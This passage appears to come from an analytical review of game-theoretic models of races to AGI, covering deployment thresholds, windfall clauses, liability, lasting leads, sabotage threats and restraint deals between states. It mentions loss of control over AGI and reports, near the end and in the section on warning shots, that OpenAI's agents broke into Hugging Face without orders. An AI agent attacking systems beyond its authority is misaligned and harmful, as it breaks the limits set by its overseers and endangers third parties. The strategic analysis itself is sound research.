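### Will the rival deploy anyway?

When the prize is 6, a player that deploys expects to lose 3. If neither player deployed, neither would lose anything. Deploying makes sense only if the rival would otherwise deploy, because a player that waits would then lose 5.

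The preemption game gives one reason to expect that. Suppose both players believe the prize will one day pass 12. Each then tries to deploy just before the other, like the settlers racing for land. Unlike the settlers, these players keep moving earlier even when they expect a loss, because the follower bears the same risk and gets no prize. They stop only when the prize is down to 2. Progress in safety research can have the same effect. Once the chance of safety reaches 90%, a prize of about 2.2 is worth the risk, so players who expect that day want to deploy just before it. This preemption stops if they doubt that deployment will ever be worthwhile, or if they can make an agreement that holds.

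In practice a player would have to guess. If it puts the chance that its rival will deploy anyway at *q*, and the follower gets nothing, it should deploy when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold if a disaster costs 10 | Threshold if a disaster costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 7 | 12 |
| 0% | 12 | 22 |

The first row is the only one in which the cost of disaster has no effect. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a worse war does deter a first strike. But he compares a first strike with peace, while he compares deploying AGI with letting the rival deploy it. If he compared deploying AGI with nobody deploying it, a worse disaster would deter deployment too.

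The disaster must also hit both players equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers that follow safety procedures pay more and move more slowly, but only those that ignore them risk a disaster. If that were true in Tan's example, a follower would have nothing to fear from the leader's failure, and nobody would want to go first until the prize reached 12. The assumption that only the careless developer is at risk may fit a faulty product fairly well, but it fits a loss of control over AGI badly.

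Finally, the rival must be just as unsafe. If the rival's AGI had an 80% chance of being safe, a player with a 50% chance should let the rival go first unless the prize exceeded 8. If the player thought the rival's chance was only 45%, the prize needed to justify going first would fall to 1, or to 0 if the loss from a disaster were 20. Tan calls this extra motive to race the "saviour premium" and finds it in the reasons that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given for competing. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one and both hurry for the sake of safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome, and in Tan's model that actor may be the one most afraid of disaster.

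Tan also predicts that a limited accident, a "warning shot", would do little to slow the race, because it would change only what people believe about *D*, the harm from a disaster. That follows if each player is certain that its rival will deploy. But if each thinks its rival is as likely to deploy as not, doubling the expected harm raises the threshold from 7 to 12. OpenAI paused some of its training after accidents in 2026 without waiting for its rivals, but this is weak evidence against Tan. Breaking into another company has consequences that fall on OpenAI alone, and such consequences deter a player in his model too.

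### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, treats racing as a choice for both sides. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

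Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from ½ to 1 − *x*. Restraint is therefore stable if

*c* > (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is a quarter. Accelerating alone then adds 2 to a country's payoff, before counting the danger. If the danger subtracts 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does and both end up with 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. If the danger subtracts 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5 instead of 6, so neither has reason to accelerate if the other holds back.

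But mutual acceleration is also stable, however large *c* is. A country whose rival accelerates loses *c* whatever it does, so *c* doesn't affect its choice, just as in Tan's model. With *c* at 3, it gets 3 by accelerating too and only 1 by holding back. Tan says that his model covers a race already under way, while the RAND model covers the choice before it starts. The distinction is fair, but a race under way can still slow down if each side comes to believe the other will slow down too.

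Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint. Evidence that a rival is keeping an agreement is reassuring, but the older finding that information makes a race more dangerous concerns a different kind of information, such as learning that a rival is only slightly behind. Inspectors would probably reveal both kinds. Tan expects good monitoring to calm the early stages of a race, when neither side is close to AGI, but to set off a sprint if it shows that one side is about to deploy.

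### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that two self-interested states could both choose a moratorium on superintelligence. Their preprint is not peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, one state may be ahead of the other, and each chooses to pause or race. If the winner paused, its AI is safe. If it raced, there is a 15% risk of disaster, a rough estimate from surveys of AI researchers. That risk may not deter governments, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they could not accept falling behind.

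Let *C* be the cost of a disaster, measured against a safe win worth 1. Let *W* be the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all), and let *r* be the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Racing gives a speed boost *b*, which matters less when luck plays a larger part. With a 15% risk, a state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

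*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*^(−*b*))*r* − 1,

where *e* is now the mathematical constant. It pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(*e*^*b* − 1)*r* − 1.

Applying both conditions to both states gives four "worlds". In *Preemption*, both race. In *Trust*, both prefer a joint pause, but each would race if it expected the other to. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In *Safe Harmony*, a joint pause is the only stable outcome. The table gives the disaster costs that produce each world for two winner-takes-all rivals with *b* = 1.5, and for three variations.

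| Situation | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals level | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| Level, luck matters more (*b* = 0.75) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | none | above 2.2 |
| Level, winner's advantage of 0.7 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | none | above 5.9 |
| One ahead by 0.2 | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

In the last row, the lead is slightly larger than the 0.15 the laggard can gain by cutting safety. Such a lead makes the leader willing to pause sooner but gives the laggard a reason to race.

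Anyone who thinks superintelligence could cause extinction would probably put *C* above 9, which would make a pause look easy. But Safe Harmony between level rivals depends on the odd assumption that a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning. Because that state would then deploy safely, its pause reduces the danger. An 18% chance seems too high for a country that has stopped development. If the chance were zero, the cost of disaster would again have no effect on a state's choice once its rival was racing, and Safe Harmony would disappear. Trust is the more believable result because it would remain.

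Roussel and colleagues describe the second row's variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their equations one state always wins, so the variable measures how much luck affects which state wins. A chance that no state succeeds might have a different effect.

They also argue that the perceived harm from a disaster is rising, which would move the world towards a pause. Their evidence about the public is reasonable. In a 2025 poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Their evidence about governments comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, when President Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

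### Sharing the prize

In all these models, a smaller gap between first and second place weakens the race. Tan calculates how small the gap would have to be. In his example, where a disaster counts as a loss of 10, the two thresholds move together as the follower's share grows.

| Follower's share | Going first beats following above | Deployment is worth the risk above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 12 |
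| 20% | 3.3 | 15 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
| 45.5% | 22 | 22 |

The thresholds meet at a share of

(1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*) = 5/11.

They also meet at 22, the point where deployment benefits the two players combined. Giving the loser a small share of the reward hardly helps, and the share required approaches half as the disaster gets worse. At exactly half, neither player would want to deploy first, because the leader would pay the whole cost of deployment for the same reward. Each might then wait for the other even after deployment had become safe. Tan thinks erring toward delay is acceptable, since the benefits of AGI can be recovered after a delay but not after a disaster that ruins the world.

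One way to share the prize is a *windfall clause*, in which developers promise to give away much of any extremely large profit from AI. Bova and colleagues add one to the model by Armstrong and colleagues to see whether firms would sign. If the two teams with enmity of 1 each regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, pledging half the prize lowers the risk of disaster from 83% to 73%. Each firm's expected payoff also rises, from 0.08 to 0.15, because the lower risk more than makes up for the smaller prize. If both pledge everything, neither gains by winning, so the risk disappears and the payoff rises to 0.6. Firms therefore gain most from a clause when the race is most dangerous. The clause would apply only if every firm signed, so that none could hold out for the benefits without paying.

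Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. They acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but reply that firms have a strong incentive to find a credible way to commit. An incentive to make a binding promise doesn't make one possible, however, as the commitment problem between rising and declining states shows. Such a promise is hardest to enforce against a winner with a decisive strategic advantage, which is when the losers would need it most. Companies can partly get around this by owning shares in one another before anyone wins, as Google does in Anthropic. But those shares still depend on the winner obeying the courts, and governments have no close equivalent.

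### Making the leader pay

Tan's other remedy is liability. If only the leader pays a penalty when its AGI turns out to be unsafe, the penalty lowers the payoff from leading but not from following. In the example, a penalty of 20, twice each player's loss from a disaster, raises the threshold for going first from 2 to 22.

Nobody could collect a penalty after a disaster that ended civilisation. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. His formula doesn't match this rule, because in it the leader pays only if the AGI is unsafe, which is half of cases. If an uncertified developer always lost its deposit, a deposit of 10 would be enough.

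Neither deposit is realistic for the worst disasters. Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and that a developer about to win everything might forfeit the money. Smaller deposits would still raise the threshold somewhat, and they could be set in proportion to the damage from accidents that people survive. A government can require them from companies under its own laws, but no authority could require them from both the United States and China.

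### Does an early lead last?

How much the follower gets depends partly on whether it can catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND report, simulates two blocs of countries over the 20 years after one gets a head start of 3 to 24 months in AGI. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use, and hardware. These gaps close through copying and diffusion, and widen if AI speeds up AI research, wide use improves the AI, or the leader spends its extra income on more hardware.

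The follower caught up in about a fifth of the simulations. The leader ended up with 100 times the follower's income in 39% to 62% of simulations, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In the rest, the lead kept growing but averaged only about 30% after 20 years. A longer head start made the final gap larger but had little effect on whether the follower caught up.

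These shares depend on the range of inputs Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Nobody knows how strongly a lead in AI quality reinforces itself, so Sytsma drew the strength of this effect uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5. Any positive value makes the lead grow forever in this model, and five eighths of the range is positive, so more than 60% of the simulations were bound to end in a growing lead. The top of the range also rests on the assumption that a quarter of the leader's gain from automating AI research is unavailable to its rival.

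In Sytsma's simulations, about 96% of the hundredfold gaps arose when AI progress fed on itself, and these took about ten years on average to develop. Most of the others came from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. Sytsma also tested how well the follower could respond with a package of measures, such as controls on advanced chips, that began once the leader had five times the follower's income. At medium strength, the package prevented 68% of the hundredfold gaps that didn't involve self-reinforcing AI progress, but only 6% of those that did. The dispute over whether a lead would last is therefore mostly about whether AI can improve itself faster than rivals can copy it.

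The simulations assume that AGI works safely and can fully replace human workers, and they leave out alliances and war. A bloc with a small economic lead might still gain a decisive weapon, or lose its advantage if others united against it.

In Tan's example, rivals who expect the winner to keep everything want to go first once the prize exceeds 2. If they expected the follower to catch up enough to take 40% of the prize, they would wait until the prize reached 10. They have to choose before anyone knows which expectation is right.

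### A race with no visible deadline

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, whereas the ceasefire in Vietnam was set for an exact hour. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for a weak form of general AI and October 2032 for a stronger one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with outstanding forecasting records, assuming AGI arrives this century. The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. The institute asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

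Abraham and colleagues extend their model to show why the date matters. Each year there is a chance *h* that AGI arrives, and until then the countries earn money from ordinary AI. Let *M* be how much more a country earns each year by being cautious than by accelerating alone. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, restraint is stable when

(*h*/(1 − *h*)) × [(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *M*.

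In the earlier example with a cost of 1, the bracket equals 1. If caution earns an extra 0.1 a year, perhaps because customers prefer safer products, restraint holds only when the yearly chance of AGI is below about 9%. A median forecast of October 2032 implies a yearly chance of roughly 11%, while a median of 2050 implies under 3%. Governments would therefore race if they believed the first forecast but not if they believed the second.

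The effect reverses if accelerating gives a higher payoff in the meantime and the danger reduces the payoff by 3. Only fear of disaster then holds the countries back, and it doesn't when the disaster is distant. If accelerating adds 0.1 a year to a country's payoff, restraint requires a yearly chance above 9%.

Countries that can watch each other may be able to hold back under a wider range of forecasts. Suppose each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does, and the danger again means a loss of 1. Each country earns 1 a year if both are cautious, 0.8 if both accelerate, and 1.2 if it accelerates alone. Restraint then holds until the yearly chance of AGI reaches 50%. Above 50%, the race will probably end before the cheater loses much from the punishment.

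These calculations assume that both countries believe the same forecast. If they don't, the one that expects AGI sooner may accelerate. If falling behind in ordinary AI would hurt the other country, it will probably follow, even if it thinks AGI is decades away. Because AGI has no set date, the rush would be spread over years, not concentrated in a final week that observers could examine.

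## Seizure, sabotage and restraint between states before AGI

In most models of a race to AGI, states choose only how fast to build and when to deploy. A state that expects to lose could also try to stop its rival's project. If it believes the winner will dominate everyone else, it has a reason to act early, because the winner can't bind itself in advance to show restraint. Some American officials saw the same reason to act early during the US atomic monopoly. But data centres are a smaller target than a whole country, so a government might hope to stop an AI project without starting a war.

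### Why a state might act first

People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if both assumptions hold, China and Russia have good reason to stop an American project before it succeeds, since an advantage that large would have to include the power to overcome their nuclear forces. The two countries might decide that a limited cyber or conventional attack was less dangerous than living at America's mercy afterwards.

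Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then they aren't racing and the United States has no need to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, but such a project would use too much electricity and too many chips and researchers to stay secret. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. In that case the race is close, and the United States has no lead that would give it time to work on safety.

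A government can think AI important enough to fund heavily without thinking that a rival's success would end its own independence. But American advocates have made that conclusion easier to reach. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic hoped that AI would give a coalition of democracies "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman think this gives China and Russia cause to worry. They also cite a war game about an AI race, in which states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The war game is weak evidence, because the organizers of a war game can tell players how much is at stake, while real governments have to guess.

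The argument also depends on how the advantage arrives. The danger is greatest when a sudden leap is coming and a rival can see it some months ahead. If AI strengthened armies gradually, rivals could keep up, so nobody would gain a decisive advantage. If the leap came without warning, rivals would have no time to attack.

### Ways to stop an AI project

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about how dangerous the race is. One contributor, Karl Mueller of RAND, writes that an attacker might target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models, and the people who build or fund them. The methods range from hacking and sabotage to assassination and missiles, and states have used or considered nearly all of them against nuclear programmes.

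Hacking is the cheapest method and the easiest to deny. An intruder might corrupt a training run so that it fails for no obvious reason. But the attacker can't easily tell whether it worked, and the developer can usually start again from a saved copy, so hacking mostly just delays the rival. That may be enough for a state that believes a lead of a few months will be decisive.

Missiles would damage a data centre more reliably, but they would land on the territory of a nuclear power. They also could not destroy a model that its developer had already trained and copied elsewhere, though destroying enough data centres would limit how many copies could run.

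China could also blockade Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, or threaten its factories. This would hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, because American export controls already keep most of the best chips from China. But data centres already running would keep running, so pressure on Taiwan makes some sense against a rival that may reach AGI in five years and hardly any against one that may reach it in five months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Mueller adds that in such a war each side might attack the other's AI industry, even if AI had played no part in starting the war.

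A state may gain more by stealing a rival's work than by destroying it. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use. Sabotage would then work against China's own plan. Theft is also feasible. According to Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, RAND's experts think the leading AI companies are years away from reliably stopping the most capable state hackers.

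The leader gains little from its lead while rivals can keep up by stealing its models. But preventing theft takes away their easiest way to keep up, which makes an attack look more attractive. Katzke and Futerman point out that strict security also tends to concentrate a project in a few places, which makes it easier to destroy. These risks don't justify weak security, because criminals and smaller states could steal the same models.

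### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*. Any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert hacking, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centres. The three thought this threat already existed, because large AI projects are hard to hide or defend. They wanted governments to make it more predictable, for example by making clear how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

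The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the threatened harm is far smaller. Suppose that winning sole control is worth 100 to a state and that losing a project to sabotage costs it 10. If the chance of sabotage succeeding is *x*, the state will try as long as

100(1 − *x*) − 10*x* > 0,

which holds for any *x* below about 91%. If failure instead meant nuclear retaliation and cost 1,000, a chance of 9% would be enough to stop it. Sabotage therefore has to be almost certain to succeed before it deters anyone. If a rival has an 80% chance of noticing the project in time and an 80% chance of disabling it once it has, the total is only 64%. The threat becomes stronger if sabotage might lead to war, but a war would hurt the saboteur too.

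The trigger is also harder to define. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but a training run aimed at superintelligence may look much like the commercial run before it. A state that sets its threshold too low will attack ordinary commercial projects, while setting it too high may mean acting too late. Deterrence also requires a state to leave its rival alone when the rival holds back, and a government that has slowed down may have no way to prove it.

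Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. Mueller and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr also wrote a critical reply. In his later chapter, Mueller stresses how hard it can be to identify an attacker. Everyone would know who had fired a missile, but a state can't punish a hacker or an assassin it can't trace. Some of these attacks also cost so little that a government might try them even with poor odds. Two rivals could therefore sabotage each other constantly without either giving up its project.

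*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the sabotage proposal compelling but argues against having great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other. It favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. The proposal is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a way to keep them calm.

### Why an attack may be unlikely

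*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make a preventive attack more or less likely. Others place Burdette and Demelash at the sceptical end of the debate and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the opposite end. The risk of attack depends heavily on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI summarises the paper as saying that the race will make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that this puts AI policy experts in a trap, because explaining AGI to governments helps them prepare but may also give them a reason to attack.

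At least until recently, disbelief in superintelligence probably offered some protection against seizure and sabotage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. But it also quotes President Donald Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes that AI matters enormously doesn't necessarily believe that the loser will cease to be independent, but may not need much persuading.

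The same article gives other reasons for and against expecting an attack. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. An attack might also fail. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The Cuban comparison is weakened by the fact that President Kennedy had aerial photographs of the missile sites, since there is no way to photograph an algorithm.

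Fearon, whose account of the commitment problem underlies much of this debate, thinks nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of those that survived. Such an attack would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores and hitting them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can test. The enemy could add decoys and randomise its movements. Missile defence would be no easier, and an enemy that could no longer rely on missiles could send bombs by undersea drone or smuggle them in. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

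If he is right, nuclear weapons limit how much a state can lose by coming second. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In the two-period example from the atomic monopoly, the declining side preferred war only when it expected its position to get much worse. A nuclear state that falls behind in AI can still protect what it cares about most, so it has less reason to gamble on an attack.

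Fearon's argument covers invasion and other threats to a state's vital interests. A much richer rival could still win over a state's allies or shut it out of markets, although a government would be less likely to risk nuclear war over those. His countermeasures also take time to build, and he accepts that fear of a first strike could be dangerous in a crisis. Brundage thinks a government that expected to lose its deterrent might feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information. But hiding its weapons better and building more of them would be safer, so it would probably attack only if it thought it had no time for that.

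AI may also spread too widely for one state to keep it to itself, as it did in the RAND simulations in which the follower caught up. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI's developer would probably gain no decisive advantage if AI spread through economies as gradually as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. The developer's rivals would then never face a particular month in which they had to attack or give up.

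So far neither the United States nor China is acting as if the other's success would be fatal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds none of the secrecy or controls of the nuclear arms race and little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected to have to bomb China's data centres.

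### A long wait or a fast race

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She argues that while progress is unclear, governments have to guess what their rivals can do and tend to assume the worst. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a faster and more open race could therefore be safer. Once AGI existed, it could also help leaders predict how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade.

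Brundage thinks unrestrained speed is the problem. Competition already leads companies to cut corners on testing and security, and it would put governments under similar pressure. Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence, but with AI the balance of power could change in weeks or months. Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. They may disagree more about how much time there is than about what makes a crisis dangerous.

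Suppose a slow approach to AGI takes 20 years and carries a 1% risk of war each year, or about 18% in total. A five-year race is safer only if the yearly risk stays below about 3.9%. Kreps therefore needs to assume that racing raises the yearly risk less than about fourfold, and that the danger ends when AGI arrives.

That last condition is doubtful, because a state that gets AGI first might frighten its rivals more than before. Kreps also assumes enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress. She suggests tracking computing power and energy use, which would help, but a state racing for a military advantage has good reason to hide its work. Her argument supports openness better than it supports speed, since openness would also reduce guessing if states approached AGI slowly.

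### Promising not to use the advantage

A state in the lead could try to convince its rivals that they will be safe even if it wins. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States might do this without giving up its lead. They want it to commit credibly to not using that lead to threaten another country's survival, because they think a war with China would be far worse for the United States than giving up the option to destroy China's independence.

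The United States might not have to persuade its rivals completely that it means them no harm. To have reason to attack the American AGI project, a rival has to fear three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States will use it against them. Suppose Chinese leaders put the first two at 90% each and the third at 50%, which implies a 41% chance of losing their independence. Suppose also that an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 10% chance of leading to a nuclear war, which they consider as bad as losing their independence. Attacking removes about 20 percentage points of risk and adds 10, so it looks worthwhile. If American reassurance reduced the third probability to 20%, attacking would remove only 8 points, and they would hold back. If they had put all three at 50%, they wouldn't have attacked even without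 reassurance.

Making the promise believable is harder, and Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. The first is the commitment problem again, because a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state with overwhelming power. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. The second is that intentions change. Even if China trusted the current president, it would have to worry about the next one, and about how so much power would change either of them.

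Some of Patell and Guest's proposals would limit what the United States could do rather than what it says. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern their models' behavior. Congress could strengthen its control over decisions to go to war. More speculatively, hardware could prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. Rivals would need to verify such limits, and a government that controlled both the chips and the models might be able to remove them later. Patell and Guest concede that credible restraint would be difficult if everyone knew that the United States would win. It becomes easier if rivals doubt that outcome or expect to catch up, because the promise then only has to last for a while.

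After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A White House promise may therefore not reassure Beijing if the heads of AI companies keep talking about military superiority.

### Sharing the gains early

Governments could also agree to share the gains from AGI. Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, have argued for making such deals before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose the gains are worth 100 and each of two states values its share by the square root of its size, so that the first half matters more to it than the second. Getting everything is then worth 10, getting half is worth 7.1, and getting nothing is worth 0. While the odds of winning are even, a race for the whole prize is worth 5 to each state, so both would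 do better with an equal split.

A state would refuse an equal split if it thought its chance of winning was above 71%. At 90%, it would demand at least 81 of the 100. The rival would probably accept the remaining 19, since its small chance of winning is worth less to it than that, but few governments could easily defend such a deal at home.

As with the windfall clause, the harder problem is getting the winner to pay. Fast growth would make payment more affordable, because a country whose economy had grown tenfold could give away a fifth of its output and still be eight times as rich as before. But a dominant state could still refuse, so a safer deal would transfer something valuable beforehand, such as chips. The United States would probably object that this would help China catch up, which is true, but China's catching up would also make the rest of the deal enforceable.

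### Preparing to come second

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, assume that the United States can't be sure how AI will develop. They propose that it make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

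This strategy is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on trusting China. The United States would have less reason to attack first if it could survive a rival's breakthrough, and China would have less reason to try sabotage if American data centres could withstand it.

But a state that makes its data centres resilient to attack may look as if it is preparing to seize the advantage its rivals fear. Resilience also conflicts with mutual assured AI malfunction, which works only if each side's projects stay vulnerable. It is expensive too, and Mueller notes that a state pays for most defences in advance, while an attacker can still choose whichever weak point remains. The case for protecting nuclear forces is stronger, since a rival that can retaliate has less to fear from coming second.

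### What talks could settle

Katzke and Futerman think an agreement not to build superintelligence is possible because both sides would prefer it to a race. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. But if inspections reduced the chance of China building it to below 10%, the United States would do better to stop.

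Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It is the same situation as the Trust world in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where each state races only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman's payoff table doesn't quite show this. Read in the usual order, it gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to its racing rival, so holding back would always be best. Swapping the two numbers fixes the problem. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race 1, so after the swap a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. That result is encouraging, but it depends on the high payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were only 3, the chance would have to be above one half.

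Inspectors would also need to know what to look for. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the Kreps and colleagues collection, think that AI's military and civilian uses are often identical and that inspectors would therefore have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Their view fits the present industry better, because the companies that say they are trying to build superintelligence also sell the most capable commercial models. Brundage hopes to avoid this problem by tracking computing power. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could ask each country to account for most of its supply. Over time, however, better algorithms would let developers do more with untracked hardware.

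Cooperation on safety would be easier to start, because neither government wants the other to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends similarly sharing methods for controlling AI.

The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Neither government announced any limit on AI development, and Trump said that weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

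The incident channel may prove more useful than its modest purpose suggests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without orders from any government. If similar agents broke into a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing might easily mistake the break-in for American sabotage, and they would need someone in Washington to ask about it.
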